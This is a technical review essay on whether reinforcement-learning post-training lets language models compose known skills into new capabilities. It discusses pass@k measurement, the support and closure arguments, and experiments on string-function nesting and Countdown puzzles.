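# Does Composing Known Skills Count as Learning a New Capability?

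## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, which gives it a broad range of abilities. They then train it further, often by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. This later training can make the model much better at problems that take several steps, but researchers disagree about what kind of change this is. If the model could already do each step separately, then it learned to combine them, and it is not obvious whether a combination of old abilities counts as a new one.

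Two small functions illustrate the problem. They come from a set of 25 written for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how models learn to combine skills. One, "compress" for short, removes adjacent repeated letters. The other, "duplicate", doubles every letter. Compress turns the string "tihess" into "tihes", and duplicate turns that into "ttiihheess". In the opposite order, duplicate produces "ttiihheessss", and compress reduces that to "tihes".

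So the order matters. In the second order, compress(duplicate(x)) equals compress(x) for any string x, because doubling makes each run of equal letters twice as long without creating or removing runs, and compress reduces every run to a single letter. A model could therefore get this pair right every time while ignoring duplicate. It couldn't do the same for duplicate(compress(x)), which on "tihess" gives a different result from either function alone.

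Combinations that add nothing are easy to build by accident. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) includes the example *gravity left, then recolour 9 to 3, then recolour 9 to 1*, an instruction for a grid of coloured cells. The last step never does anything because the step before it leaves no 9 on the grid. The paper also includes a search for test programs that duplicate something in the training set. After allowing for rotations, reflections and swapped colours, only 6 of 212 held-out pairs and 100 of 300 chains of three operations computed a function that no training program computed. A correct answer to a combined task is weak evidence of combining skills unless someone has checked that the task requires it. Some researchers now apply that check to their training data as well.

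For the pair that does need both functions, suppose a model executes compress and duplicate reliably, fails at duplicate(compress(x)), and succeeds after further training. It has learned nothing about either function, and a list of the functions it can execute would be the same before and after, but it can now do a task that it could not do before.

Real models can be in this state. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small language models on two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (wrapping around, so 9 becomes 2). After training, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave each model 64 attempts at each of 150 problems that mixed the two operations in chains of two to four steps. None of the models produced a fully correct solution to any problem.

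A *primitive*, which many papers call an atomic skill, is a skill treated as a single unit. What counts as one unit is a choice, since duplicate is itself a series of smaller steps (read a letter, write it twice, move on). A *composite* is a task that needs two or more primitives, where the output of one is the input to another. Its *depth* is the number of primitives in the chain or nest, so duplicate(compress(x)) has depth two.

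### Base models, rewards and samples

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training is everything after it. "Base model" often means a model fresh from pre-training, but the debate needs a looser sense, in which it means the model just before the training stage whose effect is in question. For instance, the base model in the experiments of Yuan and colleagues had already been trained on single functions.

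The stage in question is usually reinforcement learning (RL), which is learning by trial and reward. For language models, the term has come to mean a fairly specific procedure, which *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in its simplest form. The model writes an answer to a problem without being shown how to reach it. A program then compares the answer with the known solution or, if the answer is code, runs it against a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0. Training then adjusts the network to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. With the string functions, the checker only has to run the functions and compare the output.

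Many of the experiments in this debate use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced. For each prompt, the model generates a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above average and each wrong answer is 0.125 below. GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the results. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the reward has no effect. A model that never gets a composite such as duplicate(compress(x)) right in its own attempts therefore gets no reward to learn from.

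Rejection fine-tuning, or RFT, is a simpler way of using the same samples. The model writes many answers, a checker throws out the wrong ones, and the model trains to imitate the rest. RFT doesn't train on the wrong answers, whereas GRPO trains the model to make them less likely. Standard RFT also takes all its samples from the model as it was at the start, while GRPO keeps drawing new ones from the model as it changes. Shao and colleagues also tried RFT with fresh samples, and it clearly beat the standard version on two mathematics benchmarks, with most of the advantage appearing late in training. A difference in results between RL and RFT can therefore come from the use of wrong answers, the freshness of the samples, or both.

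To find out what a model could do before training, researchers sample it many times. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single answer is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k answers fail. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give a problem on which Codex, an early code-writing model, had a success rate of 0.005 per attempt. One attempt succeeds half a percent of the time. With 100 attempts the chance of at least one success is about 39 percent, and with 1,000 it is over 99 percent.

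Since nobody knows p exactly, the usual practice is to draw a larger number of samples n, count the correct ones c, and work out how often a random selection of k from those n would include a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Putting the observed success rate straight into the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to measure the boundary of a model's abilities. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, they consider that problem already within its abilities. They acknowledge two limits to this measure. A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning, so they checked samples of the working by hand. And if k were astronomically large, even random text would eventually include the correct solution.

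The second limit matters because a language model normally assigns some probability, however tiny, to every possible next word. As *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out, it therefore assigns some probability to every finite answer that the sampling rules permit. Asking whether a model *can* produce a given solution is useless, since the answer is nearly always yes. Researchers can more usefully ask about a model's *effective support*, meaning the solutions it produces often enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. Even effective support is hard to measure, because at a success rate of 0.005, a run of 200 samples will contain no successes more than a third of the time.

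### What a composite asks of a model

To solve a composite task, a model must do at least three things: execute each primitive correctly, choose the right primitives and put them in the right order, and pass each result to the step that needs it, which is sometimes called routing. These failures need different remedies, but a wrong answer alone doesn't show which one occurred.

Routing errors are the easiest to overlook. Yuan and colleagues print a transcript in which a model has to remove the vowels from "htoek", double each remaining letter, and then alternate lower and upper case. The model had practised all three functions, but had been trained only on single functions. The correct answer is "hHtTkK". The model correctly reduces the word to "htk", but then writes out the alternating case for "htoek", as if it had not removed the vowels. It corrects that mistake, but its final answer,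 "hTk", leaves out the doubling.

Choosing can also fail on its own. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied arithmetic puzzles whose solutions were a division followed by an addition. Their base models could write such expressions but very rarely did so on the puzzles that needed them, even with a sampling budget 512 times that of the training run.

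Qu proposes two tests to separate these demands. In the first, which tests execution, the model is given the intermediate result and told the next operation, so it doesn't have to choose the operation or carry over the result itself. In the second, the model is given the first few steps of a correct solution, and the experimenter measures how often it finishes the rest. If supplying these steps sharply raises the success rate, and the model could already perform the isolated operations reliably, its difficulty is probably in putting the steps together. The result still depends on how the experimenter divides the solution into steps, and most problems outside the laboratory can reasonably be divided in several ways.

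### Stated and searched composition

In *stated* composition, the prompt contains the plan. For example, "duplicate(compress(x))" names both functions and fixes their order, so the model only has to read the nesting correctly and carry out the plan.

Countdown, a number puzzle that appears in several of the same papers, is different. The model must combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Park and colleagues give the example of 4, 3, 2 and 2 with a target of 16, which 2 × 2 × 3 + 4 solves. Any model that can multiply and add small numbers can check this solution, so the difficulty is mainly in finding it. Four different numbers can be ordered and bracketed in 120 ways, and each of the three gaps between them can take any of four operators, which makes 7,680 written expressions, many of them equivalent. *Searched*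 composition is composition in which the model must work out which primitives to use and in what order.

The stated composite "Compute 2 × 2 × 3 + 4" is the same sum as the puzzle, with the same operations and depth, but it is far easier. So the claim that "the model can compose these skills" may be true for one prompt and false for the other.

Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from failing to distinguish carrying out a given plan from finding one. Yuan and colleagues train on nested functions, where the prompt contains the plan, and conclude that RL teaches new skills. Yue and colleagues draw much of their evidence from mathematics problems, where finding the plan is a large part of the work, and conclude that RL does not teach new skills. Park and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including that of Yuan and colleagues, for treating composition as chaining one operation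 after another and so missing how much the shape of a solution affects its difficulty.

The distinction doesn't explain every result, though. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes experiments on prompts that spell out a chain of algebra sub-problems, each needing the result of the one before. This is also stated composition, but RL produced no improvement when the earlier training had included no composites. The paper describes this result as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues.

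### What depends on the answer

The dispute is partly about the word "capability", but it also affects how to predict what a model will be able to do after further training. Testers can only test the current model. If training only makes a base model's rare successes common, sampling the base model many times should show roughly what it will be able to do later. If training can also combine known skills in ways that no feasible number of samples would contain, sampling will miss those combinations, and testers would need to know which skills the model has and how readily it learns to combine them.

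Qu's three models show how hard the forecast can be. Before RL, all three performed the primitives almost perfectly and solved none of the composite test problems. After identical RL, two still solved none, while the third solved an average of about 48 percent on a single attempt. Qu found only afterwards, in the training records, that the third model had started with a handful of successes on the training problems, which the separate test set had not picked up.

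Researchers take three main positions on what such a model has gained. Yue and colleagues argue that it has gained no new capability, because RL only raises the frequency of outputs the base model could already produce. Yuan and colleagues hold that a learned composition is a new skill even when every part of it is old. Others treat composing as a separate skill that a base model may have or lack, so the answer varies with the model. Qu therefore calls the general question "ill-posed" in the abstract.

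## The view that recombining known skills adds no capability

People who hold this view accept that RL can make a model far more reliable, but they deny that a model gains a new capability when it learns to run `duplicate` on the output of `compress`. They have three independent arguments. The closure argument is about what it means to have a skill, the support argument is about how RL learns, and the sampling argument rests on experiments with base models.

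### The closure argument

A set is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always produces another member. Whole numbers are closed under addition, and someone who can add does not gain a new ability the first time they add 4,817 to 266.

The closure argument applies the same reasoning to skills. The 25 string functions and the rule for nesting them (the inner function runs first and the outer one runs on its result) determine the answer to all 625 two-function nestings and to every longer one. A model that has both the functions and the rule therefore has every combination in principle. Training may make it faster or more accurate, but it has nothing more to learn. Likewise, a speaker who understands a sentence that nobody has said before has not gained a new language, because their vocabulary and grammar already covered it.

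This is a sensible way to count abilities. Crediting the model with 625 extra skills would be odd if one rule explains them all. A tester who knew the model had that rule could predict its success on pairs the model had never seen.

But the argument works only if the model already has the rule for combining operations. The definitions of compress and duplicate determine what duplicate(compress(x)) is, whether or not a model can work it out. The speaker in the analogy already knows the grammar. Someone who had memorized a dictionary but no grammar would know every word of the new sentence and might still not understand it. Before RL, the models that Qu trained were in roughly this position, able to do each operation but not to chain them. A defender could reply that the models had the rule and used it badly. But unless there is some independent way to tell whether a model has the rule, no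 result could count against that reply.

The closure argument works for a model that already combines most pairs of functions and now meets another pair, but a model that combines none still has to learn the rule for combining them in training. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since it can be applied to compress, which is itself a chain of smaller steps. Critics object that by this reasoning nobody ever learns anything.

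### The support argument

Because RL trains a model on its own answers, it cannot reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

Wu and colleagues turned this into a theorem in the first version of their paper, from July 2025. Write q(y|x) for the base model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, and π(y|x) for the same probability after RL. The theorem is that

if q(y|x) = 0, then π(y|x) = 0.

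It follows that, as the number of samples grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's. The theorem assumes that the model gives some answers a probability of exactly zero, and that every update uses only samples from the model being trained. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold.

The October 2026 version has a related result about what they call reweighting. Suppose a base model solves a problem with probability c. They ask for the smallest change to its output probabilities that reaches a higher success rate, measuring the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution is to multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same weight w, and then rescale everything so that the probabilities add up to one. The new success rate is

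w·c / (1 − c + w·c).

With c = 0.005 and w = 199, the success rate rises to one half. The relative proportions of the correct answers stay the same, so a method that produced a tenth of them before still produces a tenth. This illustrates the purest form of the "no new capability" view, in which the model already did everything it does afterwards, but less often.

No weight can raise c if it is zero, but a weight of about a billion raises a c of one in a billion to one half. In practice, nobody can tell these two cases apart. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700. A training run that draws a few answers per problem gets no reward in either case. The support argument therefore shifts from answers the model never produces to answers it almost never produces. For the latter, the obstacle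 is the number of samples training can draw, given how fast combinations multiply, rather than a limit on what the model could come to do.

The reweighting result also applies to one problem at a time, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every problem. A model might earn its first rewards for duplicate(compress(x)) on short strings and, as a result, improve on long strings that had never earned it a reward. The theorem allows this because the model's initial chance of solving the long ones was tiny but not zero.

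### The sampling argument

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly compared the pass@k of base models with that of their RL-trained versions. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME24, 30 problems from an American competition for school students. The largest k was 128 on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME24.

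The RL models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, grew, the base models overtook them, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results were similar on programming and visual reasoning problems.

The 7-billion-parameter base model also solved every AIME24 problem that its RL version solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL version solved 19. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's successes. Yue and colleagues read its working on the GSM8K problems that it solved, but in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid working.

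They also tracked one RL run during training. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, where step 0 is the base model.

| Training step | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

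Single-attempt accuracy kept rising while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The table also shows that the base model overtakes the RL-trained models less consistently than the headline result suggests. On MATH500, the model at step 150 was still ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. The models trained with the five other RL methods that Yue and colleagues tried were also ahead, though by small margins.

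The base model solved 96.2 percent of MATH500's 500 problems within 256 attempts, leaving only 19 that RL could newly solve. On AIME24, it left seven unsolved. When a base model can eventually solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, the benchmark can show that RL makes success more frequent, but it has little room to show that RL makes new problems solvable.

Even on some benchmarks with more room for improvement, RL didn't help the model solve new problems. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL-1.5B, a small model trained with RL for an unusually long time, using up to 8,192 samples per problem. On Minerva, it solved none of the 77 problems that the starting model had failed, and it lost 22 that the starting model had solved. Across all their benchmarks, it gained 36 problems and lost 163.

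Even Minerva problems don't test composition cleanly, because a model can fail one when it lacks a fact or a single technique, rather than the ability to combine them. Experiments that vary the length of a chain of skills are a more direct test, and in these Ma and Anand found that RL did not help models solve longer chains.

Wu and colleagues did find exceptions. On boxnet, a task whose answers are structured lists, the starting model solved 34.5 percent of problems within 16,384 attempts and ProRL solved 49.2 percent. They propose two explanations. The model may have been able to do each operation some of the time but rarely got them all right together, and RL rewarded it when it did. Or RL may have taught it the required answer format. They did not run an experiment to distinguish between the two.

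The falling curves are also hard to explain under this view. Under the reweighting formula, the success rate on a problem can only go up, so pass@k should never fall at any k. When the RL model drops below the base model, something beyond reweighting has happened. On some problems the model has lost answers it used to find, which the description "RL only sharpens" leaves out.

### Whether the solutions were already there

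Yue and colleagues claim that all the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model, which is more than the curves alone support. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model, averaged over the text's tokens (word fragments). They took 16 of the RL model's answers to each of two AIME24 problems. The base model's perplexity for these answers was about as low as for its own more typical answers.

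Two problems are a small sample. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it barely rises if the difficulty of a composite lies in one decision about what to do next. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and one of them is an unusual move to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance. The perplexity of the whole answer is then only about 1.4 percent higher than if the base model had been certain to write that token.

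For most models, only the developer can check what the training text contained. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures they chose. The mixtures included three sets of worked mathematics problems with recognizable styles. Two had solutions in code, each with its own conventions, and the third had solutions in ordinary language. They then applied RL on GSM8K questions and tracked which style the models used.

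One style usually became dominant during the first pass through the questions, when accuracy also rose the most. In one run, 62 percent of the model's answers were initially in one code style and 28 percent in the other, but the less common style was more accurate and became dominant. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first style in the pretraining text, that style became dominant instead, although it was still less accurate, and the model ended up worse. In the run with all three styles, pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept pass@64 stable, with a similar pass@1. However, Yue and colleagues found that such a penalty made pass@128 much lower, so it doesn't work reliably across setups.

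*Echo Chamber* is good evidence that RL selects among habits the model learned in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about composition, because the experiment traced the style of the answers. A model could settle on a familiar style of code and still use it to combine steps it had never combined before.

People who hold this view draw the line in different places. Yue and colleagues accept that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, can give it new reasoning patterns, because a distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. Yet a solution copied from a stronger model may consist entirely of algebra steps the weaker model could already perform, and under the closure argument, learning it would add nothing new either. Yue and colleagues' position is about current RL methods, and they suggest that better exploration or repeated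 interaction with an environment might get past the limit.

### RL before fine-tuning

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that sharpening comes from the usual order of training, not from RL itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They applied RL directly to some copies. Others first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions supplied to it, and then RL on the same questions.

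When Bansal and colleagues ran SFT before RL, they saw the familiar pattern on GSM8K. SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RL then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. RL applied directly to the saved copies of the model raised both. For a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2 percent to about 18 percent. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so RL could only refine them, whereas a model without SFT had to find its own.

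Their results have several limits. Some RL runs that started from copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported figures exclude those runs. The base model got eight worked examples in its prompt while the trained models got none, so their scores are not directly comparable. On harder competition problems, direct RL was less effective relative to SFT until the team added 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the pretraining data.

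The largest k was also only 32, so defenders of the "no new capability" view have an easy reply. If RL raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, pass@32 rises from about 3 percent to about 97 percent, and reweighting alone could produce the whole increase. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, some base models needed hundreds of attempts to catch up with their RL-trained versions.

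Other results also conflict with the claim that sharpening arises only after SFT. Yue and colleagues applied RL directly to pretrained models in all their mathematics experiments and still saw the curves cross. In the October 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues compared RL and SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though not in direct response to Bansal and colleagues. An RL method called DAPO lowered pass@256 on four of six benchmarks, while SFT maintained or raised it on all six.

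These results may be consistent if what matters is whether the model has already been trained on worked solutions, at whatever stage. Zhao and colleagues point out that Alibaba has not disclosed the synthetic mathematics in Qwen's pretraining text. Their own models were trained on worked solutions during pretraining and went straight to RL, after which their pass@64 fell slightly. Nobody in this debate has tested this explanation directly.

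Other proponents of the view have simply restated it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) claims that RL "does not expand" a model, based on one RL checkpoint and an experiment that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a drop that losing one problem in a set of thirty would cause.

More performance curves on benchmarks such as GSM8K are unlikely to settle whether composition adds a capability, because they don't show which skills a model already had separately or which combinations of them appeared in its pretraining text. An experiment can answer the question only if it controls both.

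## The view that a learned composition is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues taught a model 25 string functions under meaningless names such as func_16, withheld all combinations of them until a second stage of training, and measured what that stage added. They conclude that RL can teach a model genuinely new skills.

Part of that conclusion comes from how Yuan and colleagues define new skills, as "novel reasoning strategies that enable models to solve previously unsolvable problems" by systematically combining existing abilities. This definition allows a combination of old abilities to count as new, which anyone persuaded by the closure argument will reject from the start. They defend it by citing the psychologist John Anderson, who argued that people acquire new skills by composing old ones. The rest of the conclusion depends on experiments that test whether the model really couldn't solve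 the problems before, and whether it now solves them by a general strategy or by remembering particular pairs.

### Teaching the parts before the combinations

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. In the first stage, it learned single functions. Yuan and colleagues generated 50,000 problems, each with one function and a random string of 3 to 10 characters, and included the function's Python code in the prompt. They had the model write ten answers to each problem, then discarded the wrong answers and the problems it always got right, which left about 116,000 correct worked answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to imitate the answers. This differs from ordinary RFT in that the model had the code while writing the answers but not while learning from them, so it had to memorize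 what functions such as func_16 do.

In the second stage, the model saw only function names, as in func_2(func_16(x)), not their code. Yuan and colleagues divided the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group and tested on combinations from the other. The model had practised every function in the test, but RL had never rewarded it for combining them. They compared RL on single functions, on pairs, and on an equal mix of the two. The test had 256 problems at each depth from one to eight.

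The RL method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 answers per problem and a reward only for the correct output. It skipped any problem on which all 16 answers were right or all were wrong. The model must have solved some two-function problems at the start, or it would have had nothing to learn from. The experiment tests whether RL can turn occasional success on these problems into something more general.

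### What RL on pairs added

RL on single functions raised accuracy at depth one to about 90 percent, but it didn't teach the model to combine them. Accuracy stayed below 25 percent at depth two and was close to zero at greater depths.

Other researchers have found the same thing on different tasks. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical problem solving, describes models that often scored above 69 percent on each of two skills after RL but struggled when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that on data-structure tasks, training on composites also improved the single skills, but training on single skills did not reliably improve the composites.

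RL on pairs had a very different effect. Accuracy reached 64 percent at depth two, rose from about 5 percent to between 27 and 30 percent at depth three, and rose from about 1 percent to 15 percent at depth four. Memorized pairs can't explain these results, because the model had never trained on more than two functions at once and the test used different functions from the ones it had practised combining.

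Yuan and colleagues also trained a model by RFT on the same two-function problems. It reached only 15 percent at depth two and never passed 2.6 percent at depth three. They conclude that composite problems are not enough without RL. The comparison is suggestive, but the RL and RFT runs differed in several ways. The RFT model wrote new answers in each round, so old samples explain less of the gap than they would in standard RFT. But its learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, was 20 times that of the RL run. It also learned nothing from wrong answers, most of which came from ignoring or misreading the combination. Learning from wrong answers may be the decisive difference, but no run isolated its effect.

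A problem's nominal depth can also overstate how much composing it needs, so the results at greater depths call for some care. Yuan and colleagues chose the functions for each composite at random and don't describe checking that every function affected the answer. Some of the 25 functions often leave their input unchanged. For example, one reverses the order of the words in a string, which has no effect on a single word, and another removes characters that aren't letters, which has no effect on a string made only of letters. If two functions in a depth-five problem leave their inputs unchanged, a model can solve it by composing the other three.

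The set also contains three pairs of functions that compute the same thing with different code (two rotate a string, two repeat it and two interlace a pair of strings), so a few held-out combinations may match ones from training. Some problems also join the results of two functions instead of feeding one function's output into the other. One printed example interlaces "vptqj" with the input "nar", removes the vowels from "xbh", which has none, and puts the two results side by side.

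The 15 percent score at depth four therefore probably includes problems that need fewer than four steps. This doesn't explain why RL on pairs did so much better than RL on single functions, because both models were evaluated on the same test.

A follow-up on the same kind of string task also raises doubt about how freely the learned ability extends to new functions. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) left individual functions out of RL and found that only practice on composites that used those functions repaired the resulting weakness, while more practice on the functions alone did not. Yuan and colleagues show that composing carries over to held-out functions, but they don't report how much less accurate the model is on those than on functions it combined during RL.

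### How the errors changed

To see what had improved, Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, classify answers to the depth-three problems. The first-stage model, the model trained by RL on single functions and the model trained by RFT on pairs all ignored the composition in over half of their failures, typically by dealing with only one function. In over 35 percent, they misread how the functions fitted together. The model trained by RL on pairs never ignored the composition. It answered 28.1 percent of the problems correctly, and its most common error was getting an individual function wrong, which accounted for 55 percent.

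Part of that rise in single-function errors comes from the classification rules. They count such an error only if the model has understood the structure, so they put most of the earlier models' mistakes of this kind in other categories. The categories can overlap, as in the first-stage model's answer to the "htoek" problem, which both ignored the composition and confused two functions. The model skipped the vowel removal and the doubling and only alternated the case, giving "hToEk", and it called this operation by the doubling function's name.

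The model trained on pairs first doubled and alternated the original word with the vowels still in it, then went back to the nested expression, started again, and reached the correct answer, "hHtTkK". Although RL did not teach it to work cleanly from the inside out, it did learn to make its answer follow the nesting, which the other models mostly failed to do.

### Success after a thousand attempts

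Yuan and colleagues also ran the test that Yue and colleagues had used to argue against RL, comparing pass@k before and after training. At depths one and two, the gap between the first-stage model and the one trained by RL on single functions and pairs shrank as k grew, as in the earlier mathematics experiments. From depth three onwards, the gap widened. At depth five, the RL model was 4 points ahead with one attempt and about 25 points ahead with 1,024. RL on only single functions produced no such gain.

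They call this clear evidence of a new skill. The result clearly shows that the model now solves problems it previously failed in a thousand attempts, which is more than one would expect from the sampling argument. But a widening gap doesn't by itself rule out reweighting, and neither did a rise in pass@32. If training raises a success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the gap grows from about 1 percentage point with one attempt to about 99 points with 1,024, and the curves meet only after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

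The claim that problems were "previously unsolvable" is weaker at depth three, because about 5 percent of the model's answers there were already correct before RL. Some of those problems were plainly solvable by Yue and colleagues' standard, which requires only one correct answer in a thousand attempts.

The better argument for a new skill comes from the held-out functions. RL never rewarded an answer to any combination of them, so it can't have raised the success rates on those combinations by reinforcing particular answers. It must have changed something more general. Qu therefore concludes from the experiment that pure reweighting can't explain everything RL does.

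Kong and colleagues describe how such a general change could come about. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model already takes some useful step, such as passing the inner function's result to the outer one. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between attempts that include the step and attempts that don't. Among rewarded attempts, the step is more common than before, by an amount proportional to

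p(1 − p)Δ.

For example, suppose the model passes the result on correctly in 10 percent of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 percent of those attempts and 5 percent of the others. About 57 percent of the rewarded attempts will include the step, compared with 10 percent of all attempts. If the model never passes the result on correctly, RL can't reinforce the step.

RL still selects among things the model already does, but it selects a step instead of a whole answer. Once the step is common in easy problems, the model can use it in harder ones that it had almost never solved. The support argument is correct that the model could already take the step, but it is misleading about the problems that the step makes solvable.

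### Transfer to Countdown

If RL had taught a general way of composing skills, it might also help on a task without string functions. Yuan and colleagues tested this on Countdown, the number puzzle.

The researchers used RFT to teach a second starting model both the string functions and basic Countdown. They then applied RL only to string problems and tested the models on 128 Countdown puzzles of each size, with 32 attempts per puzzle.

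| First-stage training | RL on string problems | Countdown accuracy, three numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Strings and Countdown | None | About 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions | About 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Single functions and pairs | About 35% |
| Strings only | Single functions and pairs | Complete failure |

With four numbers, the model trained on string pairs reached about 6 percent, while the others were close to zero.

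This is the most surprising result in the paper. The string problems are stated composition and Countdown is searched composition, so practice at carrying out plans somehow made the model better at finding them. The second row of the table rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any RL on strings would have helped. It doesn't rule out the possibility that training on pairs rewarded the model for continuing after its first intermediate result. That habit would help in Countdown, where the first attempt usually fails, even if the model had learned nothing general about combining operations.

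The claim also became narrower between versions. In the September 2025 abstract, Yuan and colleagues state that the model never trained on any compositional Countdown problem. In their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, they say only that it never trained on such problems *with RL*. Even the easiest Countdown puzzle requires choosing an operation that combines two numbers to reach the target, so a model that has practised such puzzles has already done a little searching. The string training may have extended that ability instead of creating it.

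*From Atomic to Composite*, a separate project, also provides evidence that models need to learn the parts first. It uses questions that chain facts about invented people, such as the phone number of the boss of someone's roommate. Models that learned the separate skills before RL on the combined questions did much better than models trained directly on the combined questions, especially on the hardest tests.

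### The reranking illusion

Many earlier experiments found that RL added nothing at large k. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call the reranking illusion, in which a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems makes it look as if a model that has learned a new skill has only reordered answers it could already produce.

A benchmark might have 90 easy problems and 10 that need deep composition. With a thousand attempts at each problem, the base model solves all the easy ones and none of the deep ones. After RL, it solves five of the deep ones but fails on five of the easy ones. Pass@1000 is 90 percent both before and after RL, so the total doesn't show that the model can now solve a kind of problem it couldn't solve before.

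They also suggest that RL gives a model little incentive to learn a skill if the base model can already solve the training problems, or if those problems never require the skill. They attribute *OMEGA*'s negative result to the second condition, since its models trained on separate skills. In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues say that the negative results in earlier work may come mainly from inappropriate evaluation.

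The explanation fits Yue and colleagues' MATH500 results well, since their base model left RL little room for improvement. It fits Wu and colleagues' Minerva results less well, because the model had plenty of room to improve and still solved no new problems after long RL training.

A defender could say that the training didn't reward the right kind of composition. This claim can be tested in the string experiment, because the single-function and two-function runs differ in exactly that respect. For mathematics, nobody has a comparable list of which skills a problem needs and which the model already combines. Multi-step mathematics problems also inherently reward some composition. Unless researchers can say in advance which training problems reward the right kind, they can explain away any failure by saying that the training lacked such problems.

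### Whether the first stage hid an existing ability

A more serious objection to the string experiment itself is that perhaps Llama could already compose functions, the first stage of training suppressed that ability, and RL brought it back.

Before the experiment, Llama had been trained on a great deal of code, which is full of nested calls. It also carried out small compositions while producing the first-stage data. One of the functions that Yuan and colleagues describe as non-decomposable appends a reversed copy of a string to the original, yet reversing a string is another function on their list. A model given the code has to reverse the string and then join the result to the original.

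The first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 answers, each dealing with a single named function. A model could easily learn from these to stop after one function. That would produce the errors Gemini found, where the model explains one function, applies it and gives the result as its final answer. RL on pairs would then quickly penalize the habit.

*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports this kind of loss and recovery on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems, which are unlike the models' training data. Performance on these problems fell in the later part of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). RL then restored much of what the models had lost, but rarely took them beyond their best level during SFT.

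There is also some evidence about the cause. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that fine-tuning causes more forgetting the further it moves a model's outputs from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. RL tends to stay close to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that, in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, supervised fine-tuning disrupted more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities than RL did.

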